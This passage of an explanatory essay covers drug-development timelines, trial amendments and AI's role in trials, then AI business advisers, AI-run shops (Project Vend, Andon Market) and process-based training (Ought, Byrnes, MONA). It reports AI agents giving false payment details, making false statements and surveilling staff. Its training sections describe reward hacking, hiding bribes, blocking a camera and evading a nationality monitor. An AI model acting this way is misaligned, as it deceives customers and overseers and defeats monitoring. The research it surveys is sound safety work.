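5. For each trial, the company writes a *protocol*, which specifies who can take part, what they receive, what doctors measure and how statisticians will analyse the results. Doctors and nurses carry it out.
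6. Phase I trials mainly test safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for a useful dose and for signs that the drug works in patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.
7. The company submits all its data in a marketing application. The regulator's scientists check the analyses, and inspectors may visit factories and hospitals.
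8. The regulator asks questions. The company answers with explanations, new analyses or sometimes another trial, and the regulator approves or refuses the drug.

*Trained Immunity*, a guide to drug development, adds a meeting between Phases II and III. By then, regulators have accepted the dose the company wants to use in its largest trials.

### How long each stage takes and how many drugs fail

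| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 3 to 5 years | about 50% |
| Laboratory and animal tests | about 1 year | 69% |
| Application to begin human trials | 30 days (US) | 81% (China) |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Marketing application | 1.3 years | 92% |

The figure that half of all searches end without a candidate comes from *DrugGym*, which describes a testbed for automated drug discovery, and the usual length of a search comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. The figures for animal tests come from a 2010 estimate by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. China's regulator approved 1,483 of 1,830 applications to begin trials in 2021, according to *Quantitative evaluation and obstacle factor diagnosis of drug regulatory capacity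 in China*. The later pass rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The times for those stages are averages for 2011 to 2020 from BIO, a biotechnology trade association.

By Norstella's figures, 6.7% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016) put the rate at 9.6%. If the table's rates are roughly right, only about one search in 50 ends with an approved drug. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn that rates calculated phase by phase can be biased, so small differences between these rates don't mean much.

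*Six decades of evidence* attributes about 77% of reported clinical failures to biological factors, mainly drugs that don't work or aren't safe enough. The article replies to a critic who offered other explanations, including companies' decisions during clinical development. Either way, if a drug targets the wrong protein, a flawless trial protocol will only show clearly that the drug doesn't work.

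### Trials that one company designs and another runs

Clinical trials are unusually well suited to written plans that other people carry out. *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted* points out that everyone running a trial has to follow the approved protocol. Hospital staff are used to protocols from companies they have never worked for, and the protocol normally includes the reasons for the trial as well as the steps. International rules also standardise much of the vocabulary and record-keeping.

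Many companies hire a *contract research organisation* to run their trials. IQVIA (2026), one of the largest, offers to take a drug from Phase I through Phase III, prepare the regulatory submission and run further studies after launch. Under US rules, the *sponsor* (the company responsible for a trial) can transfer its duties to a contractor only in writing, and it keeps any duty that the agreement leaves out.

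A small company with an AI planner could therefore develop a drug without its own laboratory or trial staff. It would still need a lot of money and someone to choose the contractors and check their work. This is like sending a layout file to a chip foundry, but the result is less predictable because a contractor that follows the protocol still can't guarantee it will find, for example, 300 suitable patients by June.

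### How often companies amend their protocols

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development has tracked how often companies change a protocol after a regulator has approved it. For the latest study, 16 drug companies and contractors supplied data on 950 protocols. Getz, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact*, compared the results with those from 2015:

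| | 2015 study | Latest study |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols with at least one amendment | 57% | 76% |
| Average number of amendments | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The most common reasons for the recent amendments were requests from regulators and changes in the company's strategy for the trial. In the 2015 study, design flaws and trouble finding patients ranked near the top. Getz and colleagues report that 77% of the recent amendments were unavoidable, but the companies classified their own amendments and may have undercounted the avoidable ones. Earlier studies put the avoidable share between a third and 45%.

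An average of 260 days passed between noticing the need for a change and getting the last approval. For 215 of those days, some hospitals worked from the new protocol while others used the old one. This closed loop is so slow that, if each patient takes the drug for 12 weeks, many patients could finish their treatment before a correction reaches their hospital.

The delay comes largely from the number of people who have to agree. In *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2023), Kenneth Getz of Tufts reports that the Phase III trials in the study used an average of 120 sites in 14 countries. An ethics committee must approve the change for each site. In amended trials, about two-thirds of participating patients also had to consent again.

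Fewer than 2% of amendments stopped a trial or paused recruitment, so an amendment that takes 260 days doesn't normally make a trial 260 days longer. Getz also found that amended trials took nearly three times as long as others from the first patient's first visit to the last patient's last. But the amended trials were larger and more complicated to begin with, and an earlier Tufts comparison, also in Applied Clinical Trials, found a difference of 85 days. Amendments probably cause some of the delay, but nobody has shown that they triple the length of a trial.

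Trial amendments are also expensive. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* cites a 2016 estimate that each one costs $141,000 to $535,000 in the United States. In 2021/22, Britain's Health Research Authority reviewed 7,175 substantial amendments and only 2,674 new studies.

A US trial called S1316, which compared treatments for cancer patients with a blocked bowel, shows what the changes can look like. *Optimizing Palliative Cancer Surgery Trial Completion* counts 133 changes over five years in a trial that enrolled 221 people:

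- 91 clarified the wording or the protocol, including 48 that were just editing.
- 21 dealt with the collection of data.
- 11 changed the design of the study.
- 10 tried to make recruitment easier.

A planner that wrote more carefully could have prevented many of the clarifications. It might also help with the quarter of amendments that Getz says companies make before the first patient's first visit. People in the industry partly blame these on haste. But even if an AI planner prevented every amendment that the companies considered avoidable, the average number of amendments would fall only from 3.3 to about 2.5. The rest depend on things like a regulator's request, which the planner can only sometimes predict.

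### Writing the changes into the protocol beforehand

Frequent amendments can also make a trial harder to interpret. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* explains that if a company keeps changing who can take part in a trial, the patients at the end may differ from those it was meant to study. In an *adaptive trial*, the protocol states in advance which results will lead to which changes. Regulators approve these rules before the trial starts, so the company can apply them without an amendment.

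Suppose a company expects 40% of patients to recover on a placebo and hopes that 55% will recover on its drug. It plans to give each treatment to 200 people. The protocol could contain these rules:

1. After 100 people in each group have finished, an independent statistician compares the groups.
2. If the recovery rate is at least 20 percentage points higher with the drug, the trial stops and the drug has succeeded.
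3. If the recovery rate with the drug is no higher than with the placebo, the trial stops and the company gives up.
4. Otherwise the trial continues to 200 people in each group. The drug then succeeds if its recovery rate is at least 10 points higher.

If the drug does nothing, the trial stops halfway about half the time, so it uses about 300 patients on average instead of 400. If the drug works as well as the company hopes, the trial has about a 25% chance of stopping early with a success and about a 2% chance of stopping early with a failure.

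The halfway test is stricter because chance affects small groups more, and because the company gets two opportunities to succeed. Under these rules, a useless drug passes about 2.5% of the time. If the halfway test required only a 14-point lead, the usual standard for a trial of that size, a useless drug would pass about 4% of the time.

An adaptive trial follows a plan with branches, which works because only a few possible results matter. Depending on the results, the trial can drop a dose or change how many patients receive each treatment. The plan's rules can't cover an unexpected side effect, so an independent committee usually watches the safety data and can recommend stopping the trial for reasons the plan doesn't list.

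Regulators can also disagree with a dose choice that followed a company's own rules. The drug company Novartis tested four doses of indacaterol, a drug for chronic lung disease, and used two weeks of results to choose which to keep. Following its rules, Novartis kept 150 and 300 micrograms, and European regulators approved both in 2009. The FDA asked for more evidence about lower doses and in 2011 approved 75 micrograms, which Novartis had dropped from the trial.

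### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills people within a few years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) names the programs it used, and the published studies show what people did:

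| Step | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Target | PandaOmics identified TNIK as a promising target | Tested the effects of blocking TNIK in the laboratory |
| Molecule | Chemistry42 generated and improved the structure | Made the drug and tested it in animals |
| Human trials | inClinico predicted how trials would turn out | Approved the trials, recruited and treated the participants, measured the results |

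Insilico says it uses inClinico to improve its trials as well as to predict their results, but it doesn't say what it changed in rentosertib's trials. Doctors at Chinese hospitals lead the Phase III trial.

According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a drug candidate took roughly 18 months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that this figure comes from the industry itself. Even so, 18 months is well below the usual three to five years. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people, with a separate Phase I trial in China.

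*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase IIa trial, which divided 71 patients in China between a placebo and three dosing schedules. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start. Those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Side effects included liver problems and diarrhoea.

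The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase III trial. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each for 52 weeks. The trial's main measure is how quickly patients lose lung capacity over the year. Zuojun Xu, the doctor leading the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III if things go well.

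Insilico named the molecule as its candidate in February 2021. If Xu is right, the drug will reach the market in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the search for a target began. The part of this process that AI accelerated most took 18 months.

One drug can't show whether AI generally chooses better targets or molecules. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared drugs from small companies that used AI with drugs from similar companies that didn't. The AI group had a 75% success rate in Phase I, substantially higher than the other group's, but did no better in Phase II. Too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. Roland warns that the AI group was fairly small.

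This may be because AI has so far helped more with making safe, drug-like molecules than with understanding disease. Most of the companies in the AI group had used it to design molecules, often for known targets. Phase I would show whether such a molecule is safe, but Phase II is usually the first test of whether acting on the target helps patients.

### AI-written protocols and applications

Applications to begin trials (INDs) are easier for AI to draft because the facts are already in the company's reports. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) tested AutoIND, a tool built on a language model, on summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two INDs. AutoIND cut the time for a first draft from about 100 hours to 3.7 hours for one application and 2.6 for the other. An experienced assessor found no critical regulatory errors, but specialists still had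 to improve the emphasis and cut unnecessary detail.

The tool saved about two and a half weeks of one writer's time on each of the two applications, though that is a small sample. The saving is useful but barely noticeable in a project that lasts more than ten years.

Protocols require more judgment. In 2024 Nigel Markey and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading model, write sections of trial protocols. It did well on terminology but scored only around 40% on clinical reasoning. That score rose to around 80% when the model could draw on relevant outside documents. Newer models would probably do better. Markey and colleagues graded the text, but it would be more useful to know how many amendments a trial needs when an AI system writes its protocol.

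Regulators have begun to use AI as well. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language-model assistant for tasks such as reviewing protocols and summarising side effects. The next month, CNN reported that some employees said Elsa had made up studies. Roland adds that the FDA has drafted guidance for companies that use AI in their submissions, and that Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer and published a plan for using AI itself. Roland gives no figures on whether any of this makes reviews faster or better.

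If a company writes an application with the same model that a regulator uses to check it, both may miss the same mistake, as could happen with the blender's safety file.

### Which links need more than a document

Several steps in drug development are already artifact tasks: the case for a target, the design of a molecule, the investigational new drug application (IND), the trial protocol and the marketing application. An AI system could draft all of these, but people would have to do the experiments that supply the facts.

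Recruiting patients for a trial can't be done entirely from a desk. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive, reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. He says hospital staff are overstretched, and that companies send educators to help them find patients and understand the protocol. IQVIA profits from this kind of work, but his account is plausible. An AI system could search medical records for suitable patients, but a doctor still has to find time to explain the trial, and the patient has to agree.

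Development also pauses between trials. IQVIA (2025) estimated that these gaps typically add 17 months, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months. An AI planner could have the next protocol ready on the day the results arrive. Managers would still have to decide whether the results justify another trial, and might need to raise the money for it.

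Approval involves negotiation too. In BIO's data for 2006 to 2015, the FDA approved 61% of new drug applications on the first review and 86% eventually. For psychiatric drugs the figures were 37% and 91%, so a first refusal was often a request for more work. A planner can answer some questions within hours by reanalysing the data, but if the regulator wants evidence about a lower dose, as it did for indacaterol, people may have to run another trial.

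During a trial, doctors also have to make decisions that the protocol can't settle. For example, the protocol can set a level of liver test results at which treatment must stop. If a patient's results get worse but stay below that level, a doctor who knows the patient's other illnesses and medicines has to judge whether the drug is responsible and whether it is safe to continue. An AI system could advise, but its advice would depend on what the doctor had noticed and recorded.

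All this limits how much time better documents can save. Suppose a drug takes four years to find, one year to test in animals and ten years to get through human trials and review. If AI reduces the search to 18 months and halves the roughly 20 months of gaps between trials, the total falls from 15 years to a little under 12. By Amdahl's law, further savings then depend even more on speeding up the remaining work.

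Choosing better targets at the start could achieve much more than that. If better targets raised the Phase II pass rate from 28% to 56%, and nothing else changed, twice as many of the drugs entering Phase I would reach patients. Choosing a target is an artifact task, but companies usually wait years for a Phase II trial to show whether they chose well.

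## Launching and running a business on AI advice

Customers, rivals and suppliers react to a business launch, sometimes within days, whereas a drug trial doesn't make the disease any harder to treat. The owner also has to decide whether success means high sales, a profit in the first year or just staying open, because no authority certifies that a business works. A drug company can agree with a regulator in advance on which result will count as success.

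Suppose a café sells 100 lunches a day at €10 each. Each lunch costs the café €7, so its daily profit is €300. An adviser recommends a price of €9 and forecasts 180 sales, which would raise the profit to €360. If the café next door matches the new price, the first café may sell only 110 lunches and make €220. A plan can cover both cases, but the owner finds out which one applies only after cutting the price.

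*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes a laboratory market in which pairs of sellers competed. In one version, 142 participants could ask a chatbot for advice. By the end, 74% had done so, but the chatbot had no clear effect on average market prices. Real sellers know more about their customers and have more to lose, so a trial with actual businesses is better evidence.

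### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes such a trial, which ran from May to November 2023. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, most of whom sold food, clothes or farm produce or ran computer services. They randomly chose 322 to get WhatsApp access to an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4. The other 318 got links to business training guides, which they seem to have largely ignored.

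The adviser worked like this:

1. The owner described a problem or asked a question.
2. The adviser sent back three to five suggestions, each with an explanation. Its instructions told it to avoid costly or high-tech ideas.
3. The owner typed a number to hear more about one suggestion, or asked something else.
4. The owner decided what to carry out, if anything.

The adviser received only what owners typed and had no access to their accounts or shops. The researchers warned owners that its advice might be wrong.

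Over the following months, owners with the adviser reported average monthly profits of 25,987 Kenyan shillings, about 1% more than the 25,699 reported by the others. The researchers found no clear average effect on revenue or profit.

The average combines two opposite results. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing better may have gained over 15%. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 after a correction for testing several hypotheses. The researchers' own article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the 15% boost without this caution.

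### How owners chose among the suggestions

The two groups used the adviser in much the same way. The median owner who used it sent nine messages in the weaker group and eight in the stronger one, and both groups got similar advice. Otis and colleagues think the difference came from what owners did with the advice.

Without the adviser, 41% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business. Having the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. There was no such increase among stronger owners, some of whom found ideas that suited their own business. For example, a cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

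A discount can easily cost more than it brings in. If a shop keeps a share $m$ of each sale after paying for the goods and cuts its prices by a share $d$, its sales have to grow by

$$\frac{d}{m-d}$$

just to earn the same profit. With a margin of 50%, a 10% discount requires 25% more sales. With a margin of 20%, sales have to double. The same suggestion can therefore suit one shop and ruin another, and the adviser rarely knew an owner's margin.

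One of the weaker owners sold milk. When his supplier raised the price, he raised his own and lost some customers. The adviser was instructed to find out about the business before suggesting anything, but it answered his first question with five strategies and no questions. It later suggested giving customers a free litre with every ten. If he kept 20% of the price, the offer would have cut his profit on each such sale by 40%, just after he had raised prices to protect it. He then tried selling yoghurt, without success.

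The owner of a fast-food stall, one of the stronger businesses, objected because he worried that unusual dishes would raise his prices and put off customers with little money. The adviser then suggested cheap local ingredients and paper loyalty cards. This second plan was better because the owner had explained why the first wouldn't work. The researchers picked these two conversations as examples, so we can't tell from them how often stronger owners objected.

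The explanation based on discounts and advertising is less certain than the main results. Stronger owners without the adviser mentioned these methods more often (55%) than weaker owners with it, so discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. The researchers also didn't randomly assign which advice an owner followed. Weaker businesses may have had thinner margins or less cash to survive a mistake. If so, good judgment would explain only part of the gap.

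Even so, the trial counts against Drexler's idea that a busy manager can pick from a list by instinct. That works if every option is good. When the list mixes good and harmful suggestions, choosing among them is a large part of the planning, and in Kenya the people making that choice varied a lot in how well their businesses were doing.

### Similar trials since then

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably be better at asking for missing figures and calculating the cost of a discount. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a similar trial under way in Kampala, in which 166 of the 332 entrepreneurs can use an AI mentor for a year from November 2025. The mentor is meant to help them understand customers and increase demand. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

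*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reported much larger gains from a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Every firm got AI models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also got case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. This group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The biggest gains went to the most successful tenth of firms, so a typical start-up probably gained much less. The trial measured the value of learning where to use AI from examples that people had prepared.

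AI may affect businesses more evenly when owners don't have to pick from a list. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) studied AI that an online retail platform built into its service, and found little sign that it affected large and small sellers differently. In another trial, an AI tool used sales data to choose training materials for new sellers on a Chinese shopping site. Marsheck reports in *AI for social good* that these sellers earned more than sellers who weren't offered training. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the AI's choice of materials from that of the training itself.

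AI systems have done well when people judged only the written plan, though these results don't show that anyone ran a better business. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) had GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one behind the Kenyan adviser, write its own versions of 309 business plans from applicants to a start-up programme. GPT-3.5's versions attracted at least as much interest from evaluators as the applicants' own. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), which had only 52 students, those who had practised with an AI system scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who hadn't.

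Owners can check some of these documents themselves. Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, gave a business-planning tool a feature that links each claim in a plan to what the owner originally typed. Fourteen people used it to check their plans, partly in group discussion. Owners can use the links to catch a wrong price or an invented product, but they still have to find out whether customers will buy.

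### Project Vend

In Kenya, people ran the businesses with advice from the AI. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop itself. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people at Andon Labs did the physical work. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, Claudius was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

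Claudius lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, it didn't take the offer and said it would keep the request in mind.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had software for tracking customers. It also expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by the later part of this phase. Because the models and tools changed together, nobody can tell how much each helped. Anthropic's employees are also easier to reach as customers than people passing a shop.

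Claudius still made legal mistakes and gave in to pressure. It was ready to agree a price for onions it would buy months later, until an employee mentioned a 1958 US law against trading in onion futures. It offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When the Wall Street Journal tested a version of the shop, staff persuaded the AI to give away almost everything, according to The Verge. The AI also ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish.

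### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished, according to Blooloop. It also hired a contractor to build the furniture.

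Luna then advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). Luna chooses products, sets prices and deals with suppliers. The workers greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

The early mistakes were mostly ordinary management errors. Luna got staff schedules wrong and placed large orders the shop didn't need, including too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a computer-written entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about the shop, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

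Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU this was unlikely, but the shop had been open for less than two weeks, so it was too early to judge. The shop also has to pay rent and two full-time salaries, which makes it a much harder test than an office fridge.

Even a full set of accounts wouldn't show how well Luna manages alone. If an attendant clears unwanted candles from the doorway, or corrects a wrong answer Luna gave a customer, the shop's results improve and Luna gets the credit. To measure how much Luna depends on this help, Andon Labs would have to ask staff to record every problem they fix without being asked.

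### Hiring people for one task at a time

An AI system can also hire people without running a shop. RentAHuman, a website that started in 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill and location and pay them for jobs such as making deliveries or taking photographs. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* says the site's makers built it in a day and a half. By July the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

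Sign-ups are a poor measure of how much work AI systems hand out. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and found that software had posted 99 of them, though a person could have written some of those. heise online's *Rent a human* also found nonsense requests, which were probably meant to attract attention. On its Y Combinator page, the company says it is involved in more serious experiments, including an AI-managed laundromat.

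A worker who takes a single task sees much less than Luna's attendants do. Someone who photographs a shelf for $20 won't know that the shop ordered the same candles last week. A planner that relies on such workers has to include more context in each instruction and will get fewer unsolicited corrections.

### Which decisions can wait a week?

The Kenyan trial and the two shops don't show which arrangement is better, because they used different models in very different businesses. A fair test would give similar shops the same AI system, let it act directly in half of them, and have it write a weekly plan for a manager in the rest. The mistakes so far suggest how such a plan could divide the work:

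| Decision | What a weekly document could contain | What can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | A price list and the lowest price staff may accept | A customer who asks for a discount at the till |
| Stock | The next order, with a spending limit | A broken fridge or a delivery of the wrong goods |
| Hiring | The job advert, a shortlist and next week's rota | An employee who calls in sick that morning |
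| Complaints | Rules for refunds and a review of last week's complaints | An angry customer in the shop |

The delay can help with pricing. Claudius sold the tungsten cubes so cheaply because customers could argue with it directly. If it had only written a price list each Monday, customers would have had to persuade a person who knew what the cubes cost. A list can still be wrong, but the manager has time to check it against the invoices before anyone buys.

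Weekly orders cost a little in extra stock. Suppose a shop sells about 70 candles a week, with a typical variation of 20, and deliveries take a week. A planner that can order at any moment needs a reserve of about 40 candles to avoid running out in most weeks. If it can order only once a week, the reserve has to cover two weeks of uncertainty:

$$2 \times 20 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 57$$

Letting someone read the order before it goes out is well worth storing 17 more candles. But fresh food may spoil before it sells, so a shop that stocks it would do better with daily orders and a fixed limit on each.

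Hiring mostly takes days or weeks anyway, and a manager can spot an empty shift on a written rota in a minute. Complaints are the hardest to handle with a written plan. Staff can follow a rule for complaints about a cracked blender, but they need some freedom to settle cases the rule doesn't fit. They should also record the complaints they settle themselves, because otherwise only the ones that got worse will reach the planner.

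## Training a planner without rewarding results

A company can give the planner the result of a drop test or a list of complaints, and the planner can then revise its plan. The company can also train the planner on this information, adjusting the model so that it writes more plans like those that turned out well. Closed-loop planning requires giving the planner results, but it doesn't require rewarding the planner for them.

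The company could limit the planner to writing documents and still train it on real-world results. Suppose staff carry out 1,000 of its launch plans, and a year later the company uses reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever produced the plans with the highest sales. This training rewards anything about a document that led to sales, including its effect on the people who read it. If inflated forecasts made staff work harder and sell more, the planner would learn to inflate forecasts.

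### Three ways to score the same plan

A company training an AI system to write launch plans could reward each plan for the sales that followed, the sales a judge expected, or the steps the judge approved. The judge could be a manager, a panel or another AI system.

| What the company rewards | What the planner learns to write | How a bad plan could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sales after a year | Whatever raises the figure, even if nobody knows why | It pushes shops to take too many blenders, and they return them after the year ends |
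| The judge's forecast of sales | Whatever makes the judge expect success | It leaves out a rival's new model, or cites a survey that the judge can't check |
| The judge's approval of each step | Steps that the judge understands and accepts | A step has a convincing explanation and a flaw that the judge misses |

Scoring a plan by its sales can correct a judge's mistakes about what customers want, but each score takes a year. A judge can score a plan the same afternoon the planner writes it, and can reject a dishonest step even if it would work.

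A judge who rewards every plan that sounds effective may teach the planner to propose fake reviews or a bribe for the safety inspector. If she rewards only plans she would be happy to carry out, the planner may learn to describe the bribe as a consultancy fee.

One way to avoid this dilemma is to leave her objections out of the training. She can still refuse to carry out a plan when she sees a bribe in it, and training doesn't reward the planner for hiding the bribe. But a planner that keeps proposing bribes is a nuisance, so the company will want to train it to stop. That training could teach it to avoid bribes or to disguise them, depending largely on how often the judge recognises a disguised bribe. The dilemma is therefore worst for plans that she can't check.

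### The case for judging the process

*Process-based supervision* means training a system on people's judgments of its steps or proposals, not on the results that follow. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argues for it and gives the example of an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser would learn from the returns on past trades, product launches and hiring decisions. A process-based adviser would learn to imitate decisions that looked good in advance to a human supervisor who had evaluated them thoroughly with AI tools.

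One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's two main arguments is that for some tasks, such as long-range forecasting and government policy, results arrive too late or are too expensive to collect. AI systems can learn quickly to keep people watching videos, because that result arrives within minutes. Without another training method, AI systems may get much better at holding people's attention than at helping them plan.

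The other argument is that people can't write down everything they care about, so they reward a measurable substitute. As systems become more capable, corrupting the measurement may become easier for them than doing what people wanted.

Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. This is a good example of trusting a process, but the engineers had also tested the parts and learned from earlier spacecraft. Good judgments of a process usually depend on results people have already observed.

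They also acknowledge that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole on a final measure replaced more structured ones. Their approach requires splitting long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought had found difficult in its experiments.

### Byrnes's analysis

Karnofsky took up the idea in 2022 but changed what it required. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined this version in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). In his example, an AI system working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors in some cars, might think for five hours without internet access and then propose sending an email. Auditors judge a random sample of such proposals, and training adjusts only the thinking since the previous step. Nobody has to see that thinking, whereas Ought wanted to limit how much hidden thinking a system could do.

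Byrnes agrees that this solves one problem. A system trained on results might happen to gain a little money or influence and do better because of it. Training would reinforce that behaviour, and the system might go further next time. Training that ignores what happens after a proposal can't reinforce such a success. The system would still learn to manipulate its auditors, perhaps with false explanations where they can't check, but Byrnes considers this much less bad than manipulating them into helping it escape.

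He thinks a more serious problem remains. Forecasting events helps a system predict what its auditors will approve, so during training it may also develop aims for how the future turns out. Acting on those aims would usually earn approval too, so the training wouldn't remove them. In an unfamiliar situation, however, they could conflict with earning approval, a problem researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

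Byrnes assumes that future AI systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, and says that people who expect otherwise may reach a different conclusion. He would worry less about a system that learned almost entirely by imitating human writing.

He also expects the method to make systems far less capable. He compares such a system to an employee who believes that the world will end just before she sends each email, and that her boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right. She doesn't care about the reply, whereas even lazy employees do, because they know they will see the boss next week.

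In another of his examples, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. This may be the right question, but to reward it properly, an auditor would have to pick it out from a thousand similar questions that wouldn't help. That could take almost as much knowledge of the project as the designer has.

The blender company would have the same difficulty if its planner had worked through months of factory records and the manager saw only a one-page proposal. The planner could attach its reasons, and she could have another AI system check them against the records. If a question would take little time or money to answer, she could also approve it without being sure it was the best one. But if she approved every such question, the planner wouldn't learn which ones are useful.

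### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested a method of this kind in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), and named it *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

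In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training favours an action at step $i$ if it raises the total reward from then until the last step $T$:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T$$

The number $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and can make later rewards count for less. MONA uses only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

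With the blender, it could work like this:

1. The planner proposes printing three test jugs.
2. The manager scores the proposal, taking into account how much she expects the test to help the launch.
3. The training adjusts the planner using that score.
4. The toolmaker prints the jugs, and the planner reads the results before it proposes the next step.

If all three jugs crack, the planner can change its plan, but the score for proposing the test stays the same.

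Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Within each, both methods received the same feedback.

| Environment | Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests for a program, then write the program and earn most of the reward for passing those tests | Write correct but very easy tests | Write more useful tests and better programs |
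| Loans | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hint at nationality through the tone of the rewrite | Decide without using nationality |
| Camera | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the synthetic loan data that Farquhar and colleagues created, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. When they changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the model described the same finances more negatively. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. The model trained with MONA made roughly the best decisions possible without using nationality.

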